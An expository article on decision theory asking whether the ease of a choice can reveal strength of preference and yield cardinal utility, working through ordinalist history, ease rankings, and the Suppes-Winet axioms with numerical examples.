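# Can the ease of a choice reveal how strongly someone prefers one option? Ease comparisons and cardinal utility

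## Preference order, strength of preference and cardinal utility

Decision theory distinguishes which of two options a person prefers from how much more she prefers it. A choice shows only the first, since someone who slightly prefers tea to coffee and someone who cannot stand coffee will both take the tea. One proposal is to also record how easy the choice was. If choosing is easier when the options are further apart in value, this record gives information about strength of preference that the choices alone do not.

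Gates, Callaway and colleagues (2021), in *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences*, give an everyday example. You are planning an afternoon with a new friend and ask, "Movie or hiking?" She immediately answers "movie". When you ask, "Movie or museum?", she again answers "movie", but only after a long pause. She chose the movie both times, so only the pause distinguishes the two choices. Most people would infer from it that she likes museums better than hiking, although nobody has asked her to choose between those two. In the experiments that Gates and colleagues ran, participants likewise inferred a stronger preference when the person choosing had deliberated for less time. Whether that inference is justified is a separate question. Does her quicker answer show that she prefers the movie to hiking more strongly than she prefers it to the museum? If so, could enough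 such comparisons yield a numerical scale of how much she values each option?

### Ordinal and cardinal utility

A *preference order* ranks single options from better to worse for one person, and a ≻ b means that she prefers a to b. A *utility function* u assigns a number to each option, and it represents the preference order if u(a) is greater than u(b) exactly when a ≻ b. *Strength of preference*, which many papers call preference intensity, is how much more she prefers one option to another. A comparison of strengths involves two pairs of options, for example when she prefers a to b more than she prefers c to d. A utility function also represents these comparisons if u(a) − u(b) is greater than u(c) − u(d) exactly when her preference for a over b is stronger than her preference for c over d.

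Suppose that the friend's order is movie ≻ museum ≻ hike. The table gives three ways of putting numbers on it.

| Utility function | Hike | Museum | Movie | Museum minus hike | Movie minus museum | Ratio of the two differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| w | 1 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2w + 5 | 7 | 9 | 25 | 2 | 16 | 8 |

If she always takes the option with the higher number, all three functions predict the same choices from any selection of these outings. Someone who knows only her preference order therefore has no reason to pick one row over another. Numbers that represent only the preference order are called *ordinal utility*, and any increasing transformation of them represents the same order. But u and w differ greatly in how much they imply she likes each outing. The step from museum to movie is as large as the step from hike to museum on u, but eight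 times as large on w.

The functions w and 2w + 5, by contrast, agree about this. Replacing a utility function u by ku + h, with k positive, is a *positive affine transformation*. The constant h drops out of every difference, because (ku(a) + h) − (ku(b) + h) = k(u(a) − u(b)), and the factor k then drops out of every ratio of differences. A utility function is *cardinal* if it is unique up to positive affine transformations, so that only its zero and unit are arbitrary. Temperature scales are similar. Fahrenheit is 1.8 times Celsius plus 32, so a rise from 10 to 30 degrees Celsius is twice a rise from 10 to 20 on both scales, but it is meaningless on either scale to call one day three times as warm as another. With cardinal utility, we can likewise say that the movie beats the museum by eight times as much as the museum beats the hike, but not that the movie is ten times as good as the hike.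 Since each person's scale has its own zero and unit, we also can't use cardinal utility to compare one person's strength of preference with another's.

Baccelli and Mongin (2016) qualify this in *Choice-based cardinal utility*. If the differences in a utility function u match someone's strengths of preference, then v = exp(u) represents exactly the same comparisons through ratios: v(a)/v(b) is greater than v(c)/v(d) whenever u(a) − u(b) is greater than u(c) − u(d). Yet v is not a positive affine transformation of u. So the function is unique up to zero and unit only once the theorist has decided to represent strength by differences, rather than by ratios or something else. Baccelli and Mongin call such utility "relatively cardinal" and do not think the restriction makes it uninteresting. The utility scales discussed below are all cardinal in this relative sense.

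### Why economists set strength of preference aside

For most of the twentieth century, economists did without strength of preference. The change began with Vilfredo Pareto, who in December 1898 prepared a talk in Lausanne on how to get round the impossibility of measuring utility. His answer, as Mornati (2020) recounts in *Vilfredo Pareto*, was that "there is no need to measure" it. He started from indifference curves, each of which joins combinations of goods that a person regards as equally good, and gave them arbitrary numbers, requiring only that a preferred curve get a higher one. What the person ends up with depends on these curves and on obstacles such as prices and income, but not on the size of the gaps between the numbers. By the 1930s, John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen had rebuilt the theory of consumer demand on this basis, so it no longer needed strength of preference.

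The ordinalists also had an objection about evidence. An observer who watches someone choose one option over the rest can infer a ranking but, it seems, no magnitudes. Allen wrote in 1935, in a passage that Baccelli and Mongin quote, that the assumption that people can order increments of preference "cannot be expressed in terms of the individual's acts of choice". It could rest only on introspection, or on asking other people about theirs. Ordinalists thus accept choices as evidence, but only of order. Baccelli and Mongin break the position into three claims: utility merely represents preference, preference is merely a ranking of options, and choices inform an observer merely about that ranking. Someone can reject the second claim and still hold that choices reveal only a ranking. The economist Oskar Lange did roughly this in 1934. Pareto had remarked that a consumer can tell whether passing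 from x to w satisfies her more than passing from z to y, but he thought this too imprecise for science. Lange used the remark to argue for a richer kind of utility, and Allen was replying to him. *How cardinal utility entered economic analysis* (Moscati 2013) shows, against the usual histories, that cardinal utility in today's sense came out of these disputes and did not precede them.

Later writers tried to infer strength of preference from special kinds of choice. In *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, Suppes and Winet (1955) imagined a housewife who is given a toaster and a waxer and can trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Her decision would show which improvement she valued more. Others used gambles. If someone prefers an even chance of w or z to an even chance of x or y, expected utility theory implies that u(w)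 − u(x) is greater than u(y) − u(z). The standing objection, which Baccelli and Mongin endorse, is that utilities found in this way reflect the person's attitude to risk, and that nothing in the theory's axioms connects them with strength of preference between sure things. The ease proposal replaces trades and gambles with plain choices between two options and an observation of how easy each choice was.

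### The ease ranking and the evidence for it

An *ease ranking* orders choices between two options from easier to harder. Each choice is an unordered pair, such as {movie, hike}, and {a,b} ≻* {c,d} means that choosing between a and b is easier than choosing between c and d. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2021) presents this ranking alongside a preference order over options and a ranking of ordered pairs by strength of preference. Preferring the movie to the hike is the opposite of preferring the hike to the movie, but both preferences concern the same choice. Three options therefore give six ordered pairs but only three choices to rank. Because an ease ranking leaves out which option is better, a utility function that represents it must match ease to the absolute difference |u(a) − u(b)|.

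One way to find out which of two choices was easier is to ask. Experimenters have people rate their confidence in a choice they have just made, on scales ranging from a simple yes or no to 0–100 (Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Choice Difficulty*). These reports are easy to collect and bear directly on the question. But they depend on people understanding the question as the experimenter does, and most experiments pay nothing for an accurate answer. A strict ordinalist would regard them as the introspection Allen had in mind.

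Choice frequencies don't depend on what people say about their preferences. People who face the same two options repeatedly do not always choose alike, and p(a,b) denotes the share of those choices in which a person takes a over b. The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen proposed a probability of this kind in 1936 to model a consumer's hesitation, as Lenfant (2018) describes in *Probabilising the consumer*, but hardly anyone took it up before 1950. An example from Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues shows why inconsistency might be informative. Someone must pick one of four QR codes, which have 229, 232, 242 and 248 black squares, and will receive a euro for each black square in the code she picks. With unlimited time, she counts the squares and takes the code with 248, and she would do so whether the runner-up had 247 or 10. Her choices then reveal only her order of preference, as ordinalists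 claim. With a few seconds, she can only sample some squares and guess, and she makes more mistakes between 242 and 248 than between 229 and 248. A frequency near one half would mark a hard choice, and a frequency near 0 or 1 an easy one. Because frequencies consist of choices, an ordinalist can admit them and still hold that only choices count, but must give up the claim that choices reveal only order.

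The remaining kind of evidence is response times, such as the friend's pause. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, combine two regularities from experimental psychology: people answer easier problems more consistently (the psychometric function) and faster (the chronometric function). People are faster on easier problems even when they only have to say which of two numbers is larger. Every choice has a response time, whereas a choice frequency takes many repetitions to estimate, and laboratory software often records response times automatically. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out that researchers can recover response times from time stamps even in experiments that weren't about timing. A response time is observable behaviour but not a choice, so it fits neither side of the ordinalists' distinction between choice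 and introspection.

### The argument in three premises

With these terms the case for deriving cardinal utility from ease is short.

1. Ease is observable: for any two choices, an observer can establish which is easier.
2. Ease rises with the size of the utility difference and depends on nothing else, so that {a,b} is easier than {c,d} exactly when |u(a) − u(b)| is greater than |u(c) − u(d)|.
3. The ease ranking is orderly enough, and the options are plentiful enough, for the ranking to yield a scale.

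The conclusion is that a person's preference order and her ease ranking together fix her utility function except for its zero and unit.

An observer needs to know only that one choice was easier than another, not that it was, say, twice as easy. Reports, choice frequencies or response times could each supply these comparisons, but the results might differ between them.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that ties ease to utility. Ease must keep rising with the difference in utility, but it could rise steeply for small differences and then almost level off. The premise includes the words "and depends on nothing else" because the argument infers differences in utility from ease. If larger differences made choices easier only when other things were equal, an easier choice would not have to involve a larger difference, since other things might not be equal. The friend may have paused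 over the museum because she was trying to remember whether it opens on Mondays. *Revealed strength of preference* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2019) makes the same point with two people, Anne and Bob, who both turn down $25 today for $40 in two weeks. Anne takes five seconds and Bob ten, which suggests that Anne found the delayed sum more attractive. But the inference may fail if she follows a rule of thumb while he deliberates. The paper also lists the complexity of the problem, the size of the stakes and the speed of a person's movements as influences on response times, all of which the premise excludes if read literally.

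The ease ranking must at least be transitive and consistent with the preference order. If movie ≻ museum ≻ hike, the utility gap between movie and hike contains the other two gaps, so {movie, hike} must be the easiest of the three choices. If it is not, no utility function can represent both the preferences and the ease ranking.

Three options can be too few for ease comparisons to determine a cardinal utility scale. If she ranks the movie above the museum and the museum above the hike, {movie, hike} is the easiest choice, and the only open question is which of {movie, museum} and {museum, hike} is easier. Suppose it is {movie, museum}. Utilities of 1, 2 and 10 for hike, museum and movie then fit everything observed, but so do 1, 2 and 4. These scales are not positive affine transformations of each other, because the step from museum to movie is eight times the step from hike to museum on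 the first scale and only twice on the second. Now add a concert that she ranks between museum and movie, and suppose she finds it exactly as hard to choose between concert and museum as between concert and movie. The concert must then lie halfway between them, at 6 on the first scale and 3 on the second. On the first scale, she should find {concert, museum} easier than {museum, hike}, because the differences are 4 and 1, while on the second the two choices should be equally hard. Her answer can therefore rule out at least one of the scales, and further options between museum and concert, and between hike and museum, would narrow the range of possible ratios again.

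## How a preference order and an ease ranking combine into strength of preference

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show exactly how an observer can work out a person's strengths of preference from her preference order and her ease ranking. To the symbols ≻ for preference and ≻* for ease they add one for strength: (a,b) ≻♮ (c,d) means that her preference for a over b is stronger than her preference for c over d. Each ranking may contain ties but must otherwise be complete, so that for any two choices, either one is easier or they are equally easy. A single utility function u represents all three rankings if:

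- a ≻ b exactly when u(a) > u(b)
- {a,b} ≻* {c,d} exactly when |u(a) − u(b)| > |u(c) − u(d)|
- (a,b) ≻♮ (c,d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) > u(c) − u(d)

The conditions for ease and strength differ only in the absolute value.

We can make sense of the strength of her preference for b over a, even when she prefers a, by reading (a,b) as a swap in which she gives up b and gets a. Because she prefers a, this swap is a gain and the opposite swap, (b,a), is an equally large loss. The strength ranking orders all possible swaps from the largest gain to the largest loss.

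### From order and ease to strength

Suppose that an observer knows someone's preference order and ease ranking but not her utilities. In their Proposition 17, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues give a rule for ranking any two swaps from this information. It has three cases:

1. If both swaps are gains, the one that involves the easier choice ranks higher.
2. If one is a gain and the other a loss, the gain ranks higher, however easy the two choices are.
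3. If both are losses, the one that involves the harder choice ranks higher, because an easier choice now means a larger loss.

A swap between two equally good options counts as a gain of zero when the observer compares it with a gain, and as a loss of zero when she compares it with a loss. The proof is to substitute utilities into each case. The difference in utility equals its absolute value for a gain and minus its absolute value for a loss, so the inequality between two losses reverses.

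This time, the friend from the previous section has utilities of 10 for the movie (a), 7 for the concert (b), 3 for the museum (c) and 1 for the hike (d). The four options give six pairwise choices, which the table lists from easiest to hardest.

| Choice | Absolute difference in utility | Swap that is a gain | Swap that is a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a,d} | 9 | (a,d) | (d,a) |
| {a,c} | 7 | (a,c) | (c,a) |
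| {b,d} | 6 | (b,d) | (d,b) |
| {b,c} | 4 | (b,c) | (c,b) |
| {a,b} | 3 | (a,b) | (b,a) |
| {c,d} | 2 | (c,d) | (d,c) |

The observer sees the order of the rows but not the numbers. She also knows that a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d, so she knows which swaps are gains. She can infer that her friend prefers the movie to the concert more strongly than the museum to the hike, because both swaps are gains and {a,b} is an easier choice than {c,d}. By the same reasoning, the friend's preference for the concert over the museum is stronger than either of these. For losses, the order is reversed. Since {b,c} is easier than {a,b}, giving up the concert for the museum is a larger loss than giving up the movie for the concert, and (b,a) ranks above (c,b). The whole strength ranking is the column of gains read from top to bottom, followed by the column of losses read from bottom to top. The easiest choice, {a,d}, therefore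 gives both the highest-ranked swap, (a,d), and the lowest, (d,a).

The observer can also work backwards from the strength ranking alone. To find out whether the friend prefers the movie to the concert, she compares both with other outings. The swap (a,c) ranks above (b,c), and (a,d) ranks above (b,d), so the friend prefers the movie. Gerasimou (2019), in *Simple Preference Intensity Comparisons*, uses a more direct test, which here means checking that (a,b) ranks above (b,a). Once the observer has the preference order, she can recover the ease ranking by writing each choice with the better option first. For example, {a,c} is easier than {b,d} because (a,c) ranks above (b,d). Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that converting order and ease into strength, or strength into order and ease, and then converting back returns exactly what the observer started with.

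This result assumes that one utility function represents both the preference order and the ease ranking. Without that assumption, the observer can still apply the three cases, but the answer may be inconsistent. Suppose someone prefers the movie to the museum and the museum to the hike, yet finds {movie, museum} easier than {movie, hike}. Giving up the movie for the museum then counts as a larger loss than giving it up for the hike. This implies that the hike is better than the museum, which contradicts the preference order.

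### Why ease needs the preference order

An ease ranking alone cannot show which options a person prefers. Replacing u with −u changes the sign of every difference but not its size. Adding 11 then makes the numbers positive without affecting any difference, so the friend's utilities for movie, concert, museum and hike become 1, 4, 8 and 10. The six choices keep the same absolute differences of 9, 7, 6, 4, 3 and 2. Someone with these utilities likes hiking most and movies least, yet her ease ranking is identical to the friend's. An observer who knew only how long each of them took to choose could not tell them apart, even if response times measured ease perfectly.

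In this example, the ease ranking gives the order of the options but not its direction. Since {a,d} is the easiest choice, the movie and the hike must be at opposite ends. Since {a,c} is easier than {a,b}, the concert is nearer to the movie than the museum is. The order must therefore be a, b, c, d or the reverse, and a single choice of the movie over the hike decides between them. The same reasoning works for any number of options, provided that no two are equally good and that ease follows utility differences. An observer who has the whole ease ranking and one choice can then predict every other choice, and a wrong prediction would be evidence against the assumption that one utility function determines both the ease ranking and the choices.

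The idea of combining a preference order with a relation that compares the sizes of differences goes back to Suppes and Winet, whose example of a housewife and her appliances appeared in the previous section. One of their axioms makes the difference between x and y equal to the difference between y and x, so only its size matters. They prove that, under their full set of axioms, there is a utility function whose values match the preference order and whose absolute differences match the comparisons of size.

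Suppes and Winet also describe a way to compare utility differences using money. Jones owns y and v but would prefer x to y and u to v, and he can pay to make either exchange. If he will pay at least as much to replace y with x as to replace v with u, the utility difference between x and y is at least as great as that between u and v. His preferences show the direction of each difference, and his payments show which is larger. The payments need not be proportional to the utility differences, as long as he pays more for a larger difference. The ease proposal likewise requires only that ease rise with the difference.

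Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues credit the ease ranking to Suppes and Winet, but the relation means different things in the two papers. Suppes and Winet interpret it as a comparison of differences in preference, so it is linked to strength of preference by definition. If the relation instead ranks choices by ease, that link is an empirical claim that could be false. The mathematics is the same under both interpretations and does not support the claim.

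### What the preference order settles without ease

We can compare some strengths of preference without evidence about ease. If a ≻ b ≻ c, the gap between a and c contains the gap between a and b and the gap between b and c, so it must be the largest. Gerasimou's slightly weaker condition, lateral consistency, requires the preference for a over c to be at least as strong as the preference for a over b and the preference for b over c.

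In the example with four outings, the preference order does not determine whether {a,b} or {c,d} is the easier choice. Utilities of 10, 7, 3 and 1 give differences of 3 and 2 for these choices. Raising the concert's utility from 7 to 9 leaves the order unchanged but makes the differences 1 and 2. The six possible choices give fifteen comparisons of ease. The order determines nine of them, because one gap lies inside the other. The remaining six, including {a,b} against {c,d} and {a,c} against {b,d}, depend on the ease ranking.

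In *Ordinal Utility Differences*, Baccelli (2023) defines a ranking of utility differences that uses only the preference order. He argues that economists are too sweeping when they say, as they often do, that such differences have no meaning when utility is ordinal. His definition has almost the same three cases as Proposition 17, but it uses containment where Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use ease. A gain ranks above a loss. Of two gains, the one whose gap contains the other's ranks higher, and of two losses, the one whose gap lies inside the other's ranks higher. Any comparison the definition yields holds for every utility function that represents the order, so even a strict ordinalist can accept it.

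Four different options can be ordered in 24 ways, and Baccelli checks for each order whether the swaps (a,b) and (c,d) are comparable. They are comparable in 16, but in 12 of those one swap is a gain and the other a loss, which reveals little about strength. In the remaining 12 of the 24 orders, both swaps are gains or both are losses. Containment settles only four of these, because in the other eight the two gaps overlap only in part or not at all.

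Even these limited comparisons can be useful. Baccelli finds an early case in a 1975 paper by Blau, who was responding to a conflict Amartya Sen had found between respecting unanimous preferences and letting each person decide private matters. Blau wanted to set aside cases in which two people each care more about the other's private decision than about their own. For example, a man might most want his own bedroom and his neighbour's both to be white but, if one must be blue, prefer that it be his own. His preference order shows that he cares more about his neighbour's walls than his own, without anyone asking how strongly he feels. Blau insisted that this involved "no measurement of preference intensity".

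Baccelli then argues that, given enough options, completeness is the only further assumption needed to get from ordinal to cardinal utility. He proves that the gap comparisons which follow from the preference order already satisfy every other condition that a representation by utility differences requires. One of these conditions concerns adding gaps together. If the gap from a to b is at least as large as the gap from c to d, and the gap from b to e is at least as large as the gap from d to f, then the gap from a to e must be at least as large as the gap from c to f. Paul Samuelson called this condition an "arbitrary restriction" in 1938.

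An ease ranking can supply this completeness, because it also compares choices whose gaps overlap in part or not at all. If the observer measures ease by a number, such as response time, she can compare any two choices. But the completed ranking must still satisfy the conditions about adding gaps. Suppose the second and third rows of the table were swapped, so that the friend found {b,d} easier than {a,c}. The friend still finds {a,b} easier than {c,d}, which requires u(a) − u(b) > u(c) − u(d). Adding u(b) − u(c) to both sides gives u(a) − u(c) > u(b) − u(d), so {a,c} should have been easier than {b,d}. The changed table is complete and agrees with everything the preference order settles, but no utility function fits it.

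Gerasimou would not regard this as a reason to give up on strength of preference. His model assigns a number directly to each ordered pair and does not require the number for (a,c) to be the sum of the numbers for (a,b) and (b,c). It therefore allows the changed table, in which the order and the ease ranking can still be converted into strengths and back. He objects to cardinal utility because it implies that someone prefers a to b exactly r times as much as she prefers c to d, which he finds unrealistically precise. His numbers represent only the ranking of strengths, so any increasing transformation of them works equally well. The model is therefore easier to satisfy, but it does not provide ratios of utility differences. Those ratios require the further assumption that strengths add up.

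A scale also needs comparisons in which two differences are equal, like the one in the previous section that placed the concert halfway between museum and movie. A preference order cannot establish that two differences are equal, because it does not show which of two neighbouring steps is larger. Baccelli's ordinal ranking therefore contains no sequence of options that rise in equal steps, like the marks on a ruler. Two equally easy choices can supply such steps if suitably spaced options exist.

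## The axioms that fix utility except for its zero and unit

Suppes and Winet worked out the conditions a person's preferences must meet for equal steps to build up into a whole utility scale. They begin with a set of options and two relations, Q and R. Q ranks the options, and x Q y means the person does not prefer y to x. R ranks unsigned differences in preference, or *gaps*, and x,y R z,w means the gap between x and y is no larger than the gap between z and w. If larger gaps make choices easier, x,y R z,w also means that choosing between x and y is no easier than choosing between z and w.

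Besides the trades and payments described earlier, Suppes and Winet proposed observing R through gambles or through the work that someone would do to exchange one option for another. They also defended "direct appeals to introspection" in fields such as welfare economics. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues later interpreted R as ease. Each interpretation needs its own assumption. When the housewife in Suppes and Winet's example trades her toaster for a waffle iron and keeps her waxer, she in effect chooses a waffle iron and a waxer over a toaster and a blender. Her decision shows which gap is larger only if the appliances are neither complements nor substitutes. Interpreting R as ease requires that ease depend only on the gap. The proof uses only the axioms, so the theorem holds for any interpretation that satisfies them.

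### The eleven axioms

The table groups the axioms by what they do but keeps their original numbering. "Between" always means strictly better than one option and strictly worse than the other.

| Group | No. | Axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | 1 | For any x and y, x is at least as good as y, or y is at least as good as x. |
| | 2 | If x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. |
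| | 3 | Of any two gaps, at least one is no larger than the other. |
| | 4 | If gap g is no larger than gap h, and h is no larger than gap k, then g is no larger than k. |
| Symmetry | 5 | The gap between x and y is no larger than the gap between y and x. |
| Links between Q and R | 7 | If x and y are equally good, any gap at least as large as the one between x and z is also at least as large as the one between y and z. |
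| | 8 | If y lies between x and z, the gap between x and y is smaller than the gap between x and z. |
| | 9 | Suppose y lies between x and z, and w lies between u and v. If the gap x–y is no larger than u–w, and y–z is no larger than w–v, then x–z is no larger than u–v. |
| Richness | 6 | For any x and y, there is an option t such that the gaps x–t and t–y are equal. |
| | 10 | If the gap x–y is smaller than u–v, there is an option t between u and v such that x–y is no larger than u–t. |
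| | 11 | If x and y are not equally good, and the gap x–y is no larger than u–v, then there are options that divide u–v into finitely many equal steps, each no larger than x–y. |

The first four axioms make both rankings complete and transitive, with ties allowed. Axiom 5 makes R ignore the order of the options in a pair, which suits ease because {movie, hike} and {hike, movie} are the same choice. *Basic measurement theory*, a 1963 chapter by Suppes and Joseph Zinnes, drops this symmetry and uses signed differences, which correspond to strengths of preference. It uses only seven axioms and no separate relation Q, because a signed difference shows which option is better.

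### How gaps must nest and add up

Axioms 7 to 9 connect the ranking of gaps to the preference order. The earlier axioms allow the two to be unrelated. Under Axiom 7, swapping equally good options does not change any comparison of gaps. Axiom 8 is the familiar condition that a gap lying inside another is strictly smaller. So if someone is not indifferent between any two of three options, the three pairwise choices cannot all be equally easy.

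Axiom 9 says that adjacent gaps add up consistently. Suppose that someone looking for a place to live ranks flat A above B above C, and flat D above E above F. She finds {D,E} easier than {A,B}, and {E,F} easier than {B,C}. Both parts of the gap from D to F are then larger than the corresponding parts of the gap from A to C, so {A,C} cannot be easier than {D,F}. If she nevertheless finds {A,C} easier, no utility function fits. The first two judgements require

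u(D) − u(E) > u(A) − u(B) and u(E) − u(F) > u(B) − u(C),

and adding them gives u(D) − u(F) > u(A) − u(C), which contradicts the third.

She need not be careless to make these judgements. Perhaps A is both cheaper and brighter than C, while B is much cheaper than either but dark. Choosing between A and C then takes no thought, but any choice involving B requires her to weigh rent against light. If all three choices among D, E and F also involve trade-offs, {A,C} could well be the easiest of the six. The altered ranking of outings in the previous section breaks the same axiom, and there the gap between concert and museum is part of both larger gaps.

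### From halving gaps to numbers

The proof uses some of the options as a scale for measuring the rest. The friend from the previous section has utilities of 10, 7, 3 and 1 for the movie, concert, museum and hike. The observer, who does not know these numbers, sets the hike at 0 and the movie at 1, so the gap between them is her unit. On this scale the museum should be at (3 − 1)/(10 − 1) = 2/9.

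1. By Axiom 6, some outing is halfway between hike and movie. The observer recognises it because it is as hard to choose between this outing and the hike as between it and the movie. She marks it 1/2.
2. The friend prefers this outing to the museum, so the museum is below 1/2. The observer then finds the outing halfway between the hike and the 1/2 mark, which is at 1/4. The museum is below that too.
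3. Halving again gives 1/8, and the museum is above it. The midpoint of 1/8 and 1/4 is 3/16, and the museum is above this as well.
4. The midpoint of 3/16 and 1/4 is 7/32, and the museum is again above it. After five midpoints, the observer knows that its utility is between 7/32 and 8/32.

The observer can narrow this range as far as she likes by adding midpoints. She uses ease to check that two steps are equal. Once the marks are in place, she needs only the preference order to position the museum among them.

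Suppes and Winet do this for every gap at once. They assign each gap a number, f, by comparing fractions of the gap with multiples of fractions of the unit. If 1/2^m of the gap is no larger than b steps of size 1/2^n of the unit, then the whole gap is no larger than 2^m × b/2^n units. They define f as the greatest number that does not exceed any upper bound of this kind. For the gap between hike and museum, for example, 1/4 and 15/64 are upper bounds, and f is 2/9.

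Axiom 11, the Archimedean axiom, ensures that f is a positive finite number whenever the options are not equally good. Someone would violate it if the slightest difference in safety mattered more to her than any difference in comfort. However finely an observer divided a gap in safety, each step would still be larger than any gap in comfort, so the observer would have to assign every gap in comfort a length of zero, even though she cares about comfort.

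The last stage turns the distances between options into utilities. An option's utility is its distance from the hike, counted as positive if the option is better than the hike and negative if it is worse. This works only if the distance from hike to museum plus the distance from museum to movie equals the distance from hike to movie, which Axiom 9 guarantees. Without that axiom, each pair of options might still have a distance, but the distances would not be differences in utility.

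### Existence and uniqueness

Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, distinguish two problems for any theory of measurement: whether a numerical representation exists, and how much freedom remains in choosing one. When we count people, no freedom remains, whereas ages leave the unit open and temperatures leave both zero and unit open. Suppes and Winet prove one result for each problem, on the assumption that all eleven axioms hold:

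- Existence: there is a function φ such that x is at least as good as y exactly when φ(x) ≥ φ(y), and the gap x–y is no larger than z–w exactly when |φ(x) − φ(y)| ≤ |φ(z) − φ(w)|.
- Uniqueness: if φ₁ and φ₂ are two such functions, then φ₁ = αφ₂ + β for some number β and some positive number α.

The uniqueness proof uses the same ruler. Both functions can be rescaled to put the hike at 0 and the movie at 1. They must then both give 1/2 to the outing halfway between, 1/4 to the outing halfway between the hike and that one, and so on for every mark. On a ruler with marks 1/128 apart, the museum lies between the same two neighbouring marks on both scales, so its two values differ by less than 1/128. The functions therefore can't disagree about the museum by 1/100. The same argument rules out any other disagreement, however small, if the marks are close enough together.

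No additional axiom about Q and R could also fix the zero or the unit, because a positive affine transformation of utility changes no comparison. *Basic measurement theory* proves this for signed differences, and the same reasoning applies to gaps.

### Two scales that fit the same rankings

A preference order and an ease ranking can fit a utility function without fixing it, as the example of three outings showed at the start. In another example, three options could have utilities of 0, 1 and 3 or of 0, 1 and 5. Both scales give the same preference order and ease ranking, but the gap between the top two options is twice the gap between the bottom two on the first scale and four times on the second.

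These three options violate Axiom 6. Adding an option halfway between the best and the worst is enough to distinguish the two scales. This option would be 0.5 from the middle option on the first scale and 1.5 on the second, while the worst and middle options are 1 apart on both.

Uniqueness can also fail when there are infinitely many options. Suppose someone's options are small treats, with utilities filling the interval from 0 to 1, and holidays, with utilities filling the interval from 10 to 11. Adding 5 to the utility of every holiday doesn't change the preference order. It also doesn't change the gaps between two treats or two holidays, which are never larger than 1. The gaps between a treat and a holiday all grow by 5, so they now range from 14 to 16 instead of from 9 to 11. They keep their order among themselves and are still larger than all the other gaps, so the ease ranking stays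 the same.

An observer could learn from such a person exactly how the treats compare with one another, and how the holidays compare with one another. She could even establish that a gap between two treats equals a gap between two holidays. But she could not learn how far the holidays are above the treats, only that the distance is more than 1.

In this case the observer has to halve the distance between the best treat and the worst holiday several times, because one midpoint is not enough. An option at that midpoint would be at 5.5 on the original scale and at 8 on the altered one. On both scales it is further from every other option than any two treats, or any two holidays, are from each other. Four rounds of halving divide the distance of 9 on the original scale into sixteen steps of 9/16, which are small enough to compare with gaps between treats. The observer will find two treats exactly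 one step apart. On the altered scale, the steps would be 14/16 and would match a different pair of treats.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the options form a connected space, one that, unlike the treats and the holidays, does not split into separate pieces. Their Lemma 2 states that a continuous utility function representing the rankings on such a space is cardinally unique. If one option has utility 1 and another has utility 10, continuity and connectedness ensure that every number in between is the utility of some option. Any two options therefore have a midpoint.

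Lemma 18 states that two continuous functions v and w on a connected space represent the same preference order and ease ranking exactly when w = κv + ξ with κ positive. If v and w order the options in the same way, agreement about midpoints is enough to guarantee this relation. When they always agree on which option is halfway between two others, they also agree on quarters, eighths and all finer divisions once an observer has aligned their zeros and units. Continuity extends the agreement to the points in between.

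Both assumptions are necessary for this argument. The lengths of a holiday form a connected set, but someone's utility might rise smoothly from 0 to 1 over the first week and then jump past 10 as soon as the holiday is long enough for a trip overseas. Her utilities would again form two groups with a wide gap between them.

Yet neither assumption is necessary for uniqueness itself. If the holidays had utilities from 1.5 to 2.5, there would still be a hole between the pieces, but it would be 0.5 wide, the same as the distance between treats at 0 and 0.5. Any shift of the holidays would make these distances unequal. Suppes and Winet's axioms allow holes too. For example, they hold if the utilities are all the fractions between 0 and 1 whose denominators are powers of two, which leaves out 1/3 and most other numbers.

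### Gaps without a preference order

Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky (1971), in the first volume of *Foundations of Measurement*, showed how much of the scale can be recovered without the relation Q. Their *absolute-difference structures* contain only a ranking of unsigned gaps. The preference order previously determined which options lie between which others. Here, b is between a and c if the gap between a and c is at least as large as each of the other two gaps. The axioms require betweenness to behave as it does for points on a line. For instance, if b is between a and c, and c is between a and d, then b must be between a and d. Other axioms make adjacent gaps add up consistently, require any larger gap to contain a copy of a smaller one, and exclude infinitely small gaps.

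The resulting function φ is unique up to a transformation αφ + β, where α may be negative, so the scale can be reversed. One observed choice settles the direction, as it did for the friend's ease ranking earlier. In principle, a complete ease ranking and one choice are therefore enough for cardinal utility, and adding Suppes and Winet's relation Q doesn't make the scale more precise.

*Foundations of Measurement*, like Suppes and Winet, uses only the order of the gaps. *Difference measurement spaces* instead starts with a number for each pair of options and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for these numbers to be distances between points on a line. For any three options, the largest of the three numbers must equal the sum of the other two. Raw response times or confidence ratings are unlikely to meet this condition, even if they rank all the gaps correctly. For example, someone might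 take eight seconds over a small gap, four over a gap twice as large, and five over one in between. A ranking uses these numbers only to determine which gap is larger.

### Finite sets of options

A finite set of options can satisfy all eleven axioms only if the person is indifferent between all of them, because otherwise two neighbouring options would have no midpoint in the set. Suppes and Winet acknowledge that their six household appliances are too few and expect that adding more would bring the set closer to satisfying the axioms.

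For a finite set of options, *Basic measurement theory* replaces the existence axioms with the condition that neighbouring options are equally spaced. The utilities are then again unique except for their zero and unit. An experimenter could look for a series of outings in which every choice between neighbours is equally hard, and use them as a standard set. Any other outing falls between two neighbours in the set, which gives its utility to within one step. A chemist weighs a sample in the same way with a balance and a set of standard weights, and smaller weights give a more accurate result.

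A finite set of options can have a unique scale even if they are not equally spaced. *Unique finite difference measurement* (1988) studies how many equalities between gaps are needed. With n + 1 options, there are n gaps between neighbours, and fixing all their ratios takes n − 1 independent equations. Suppose four options have utilities 0, 1, 2 and 4. The two lower gaps are equal, and the top gap equals their sum. These two equations determine the three gaps except for the unit. With utilities 0, 1 and 3, there are two gaps but no equation to fix their ratio.

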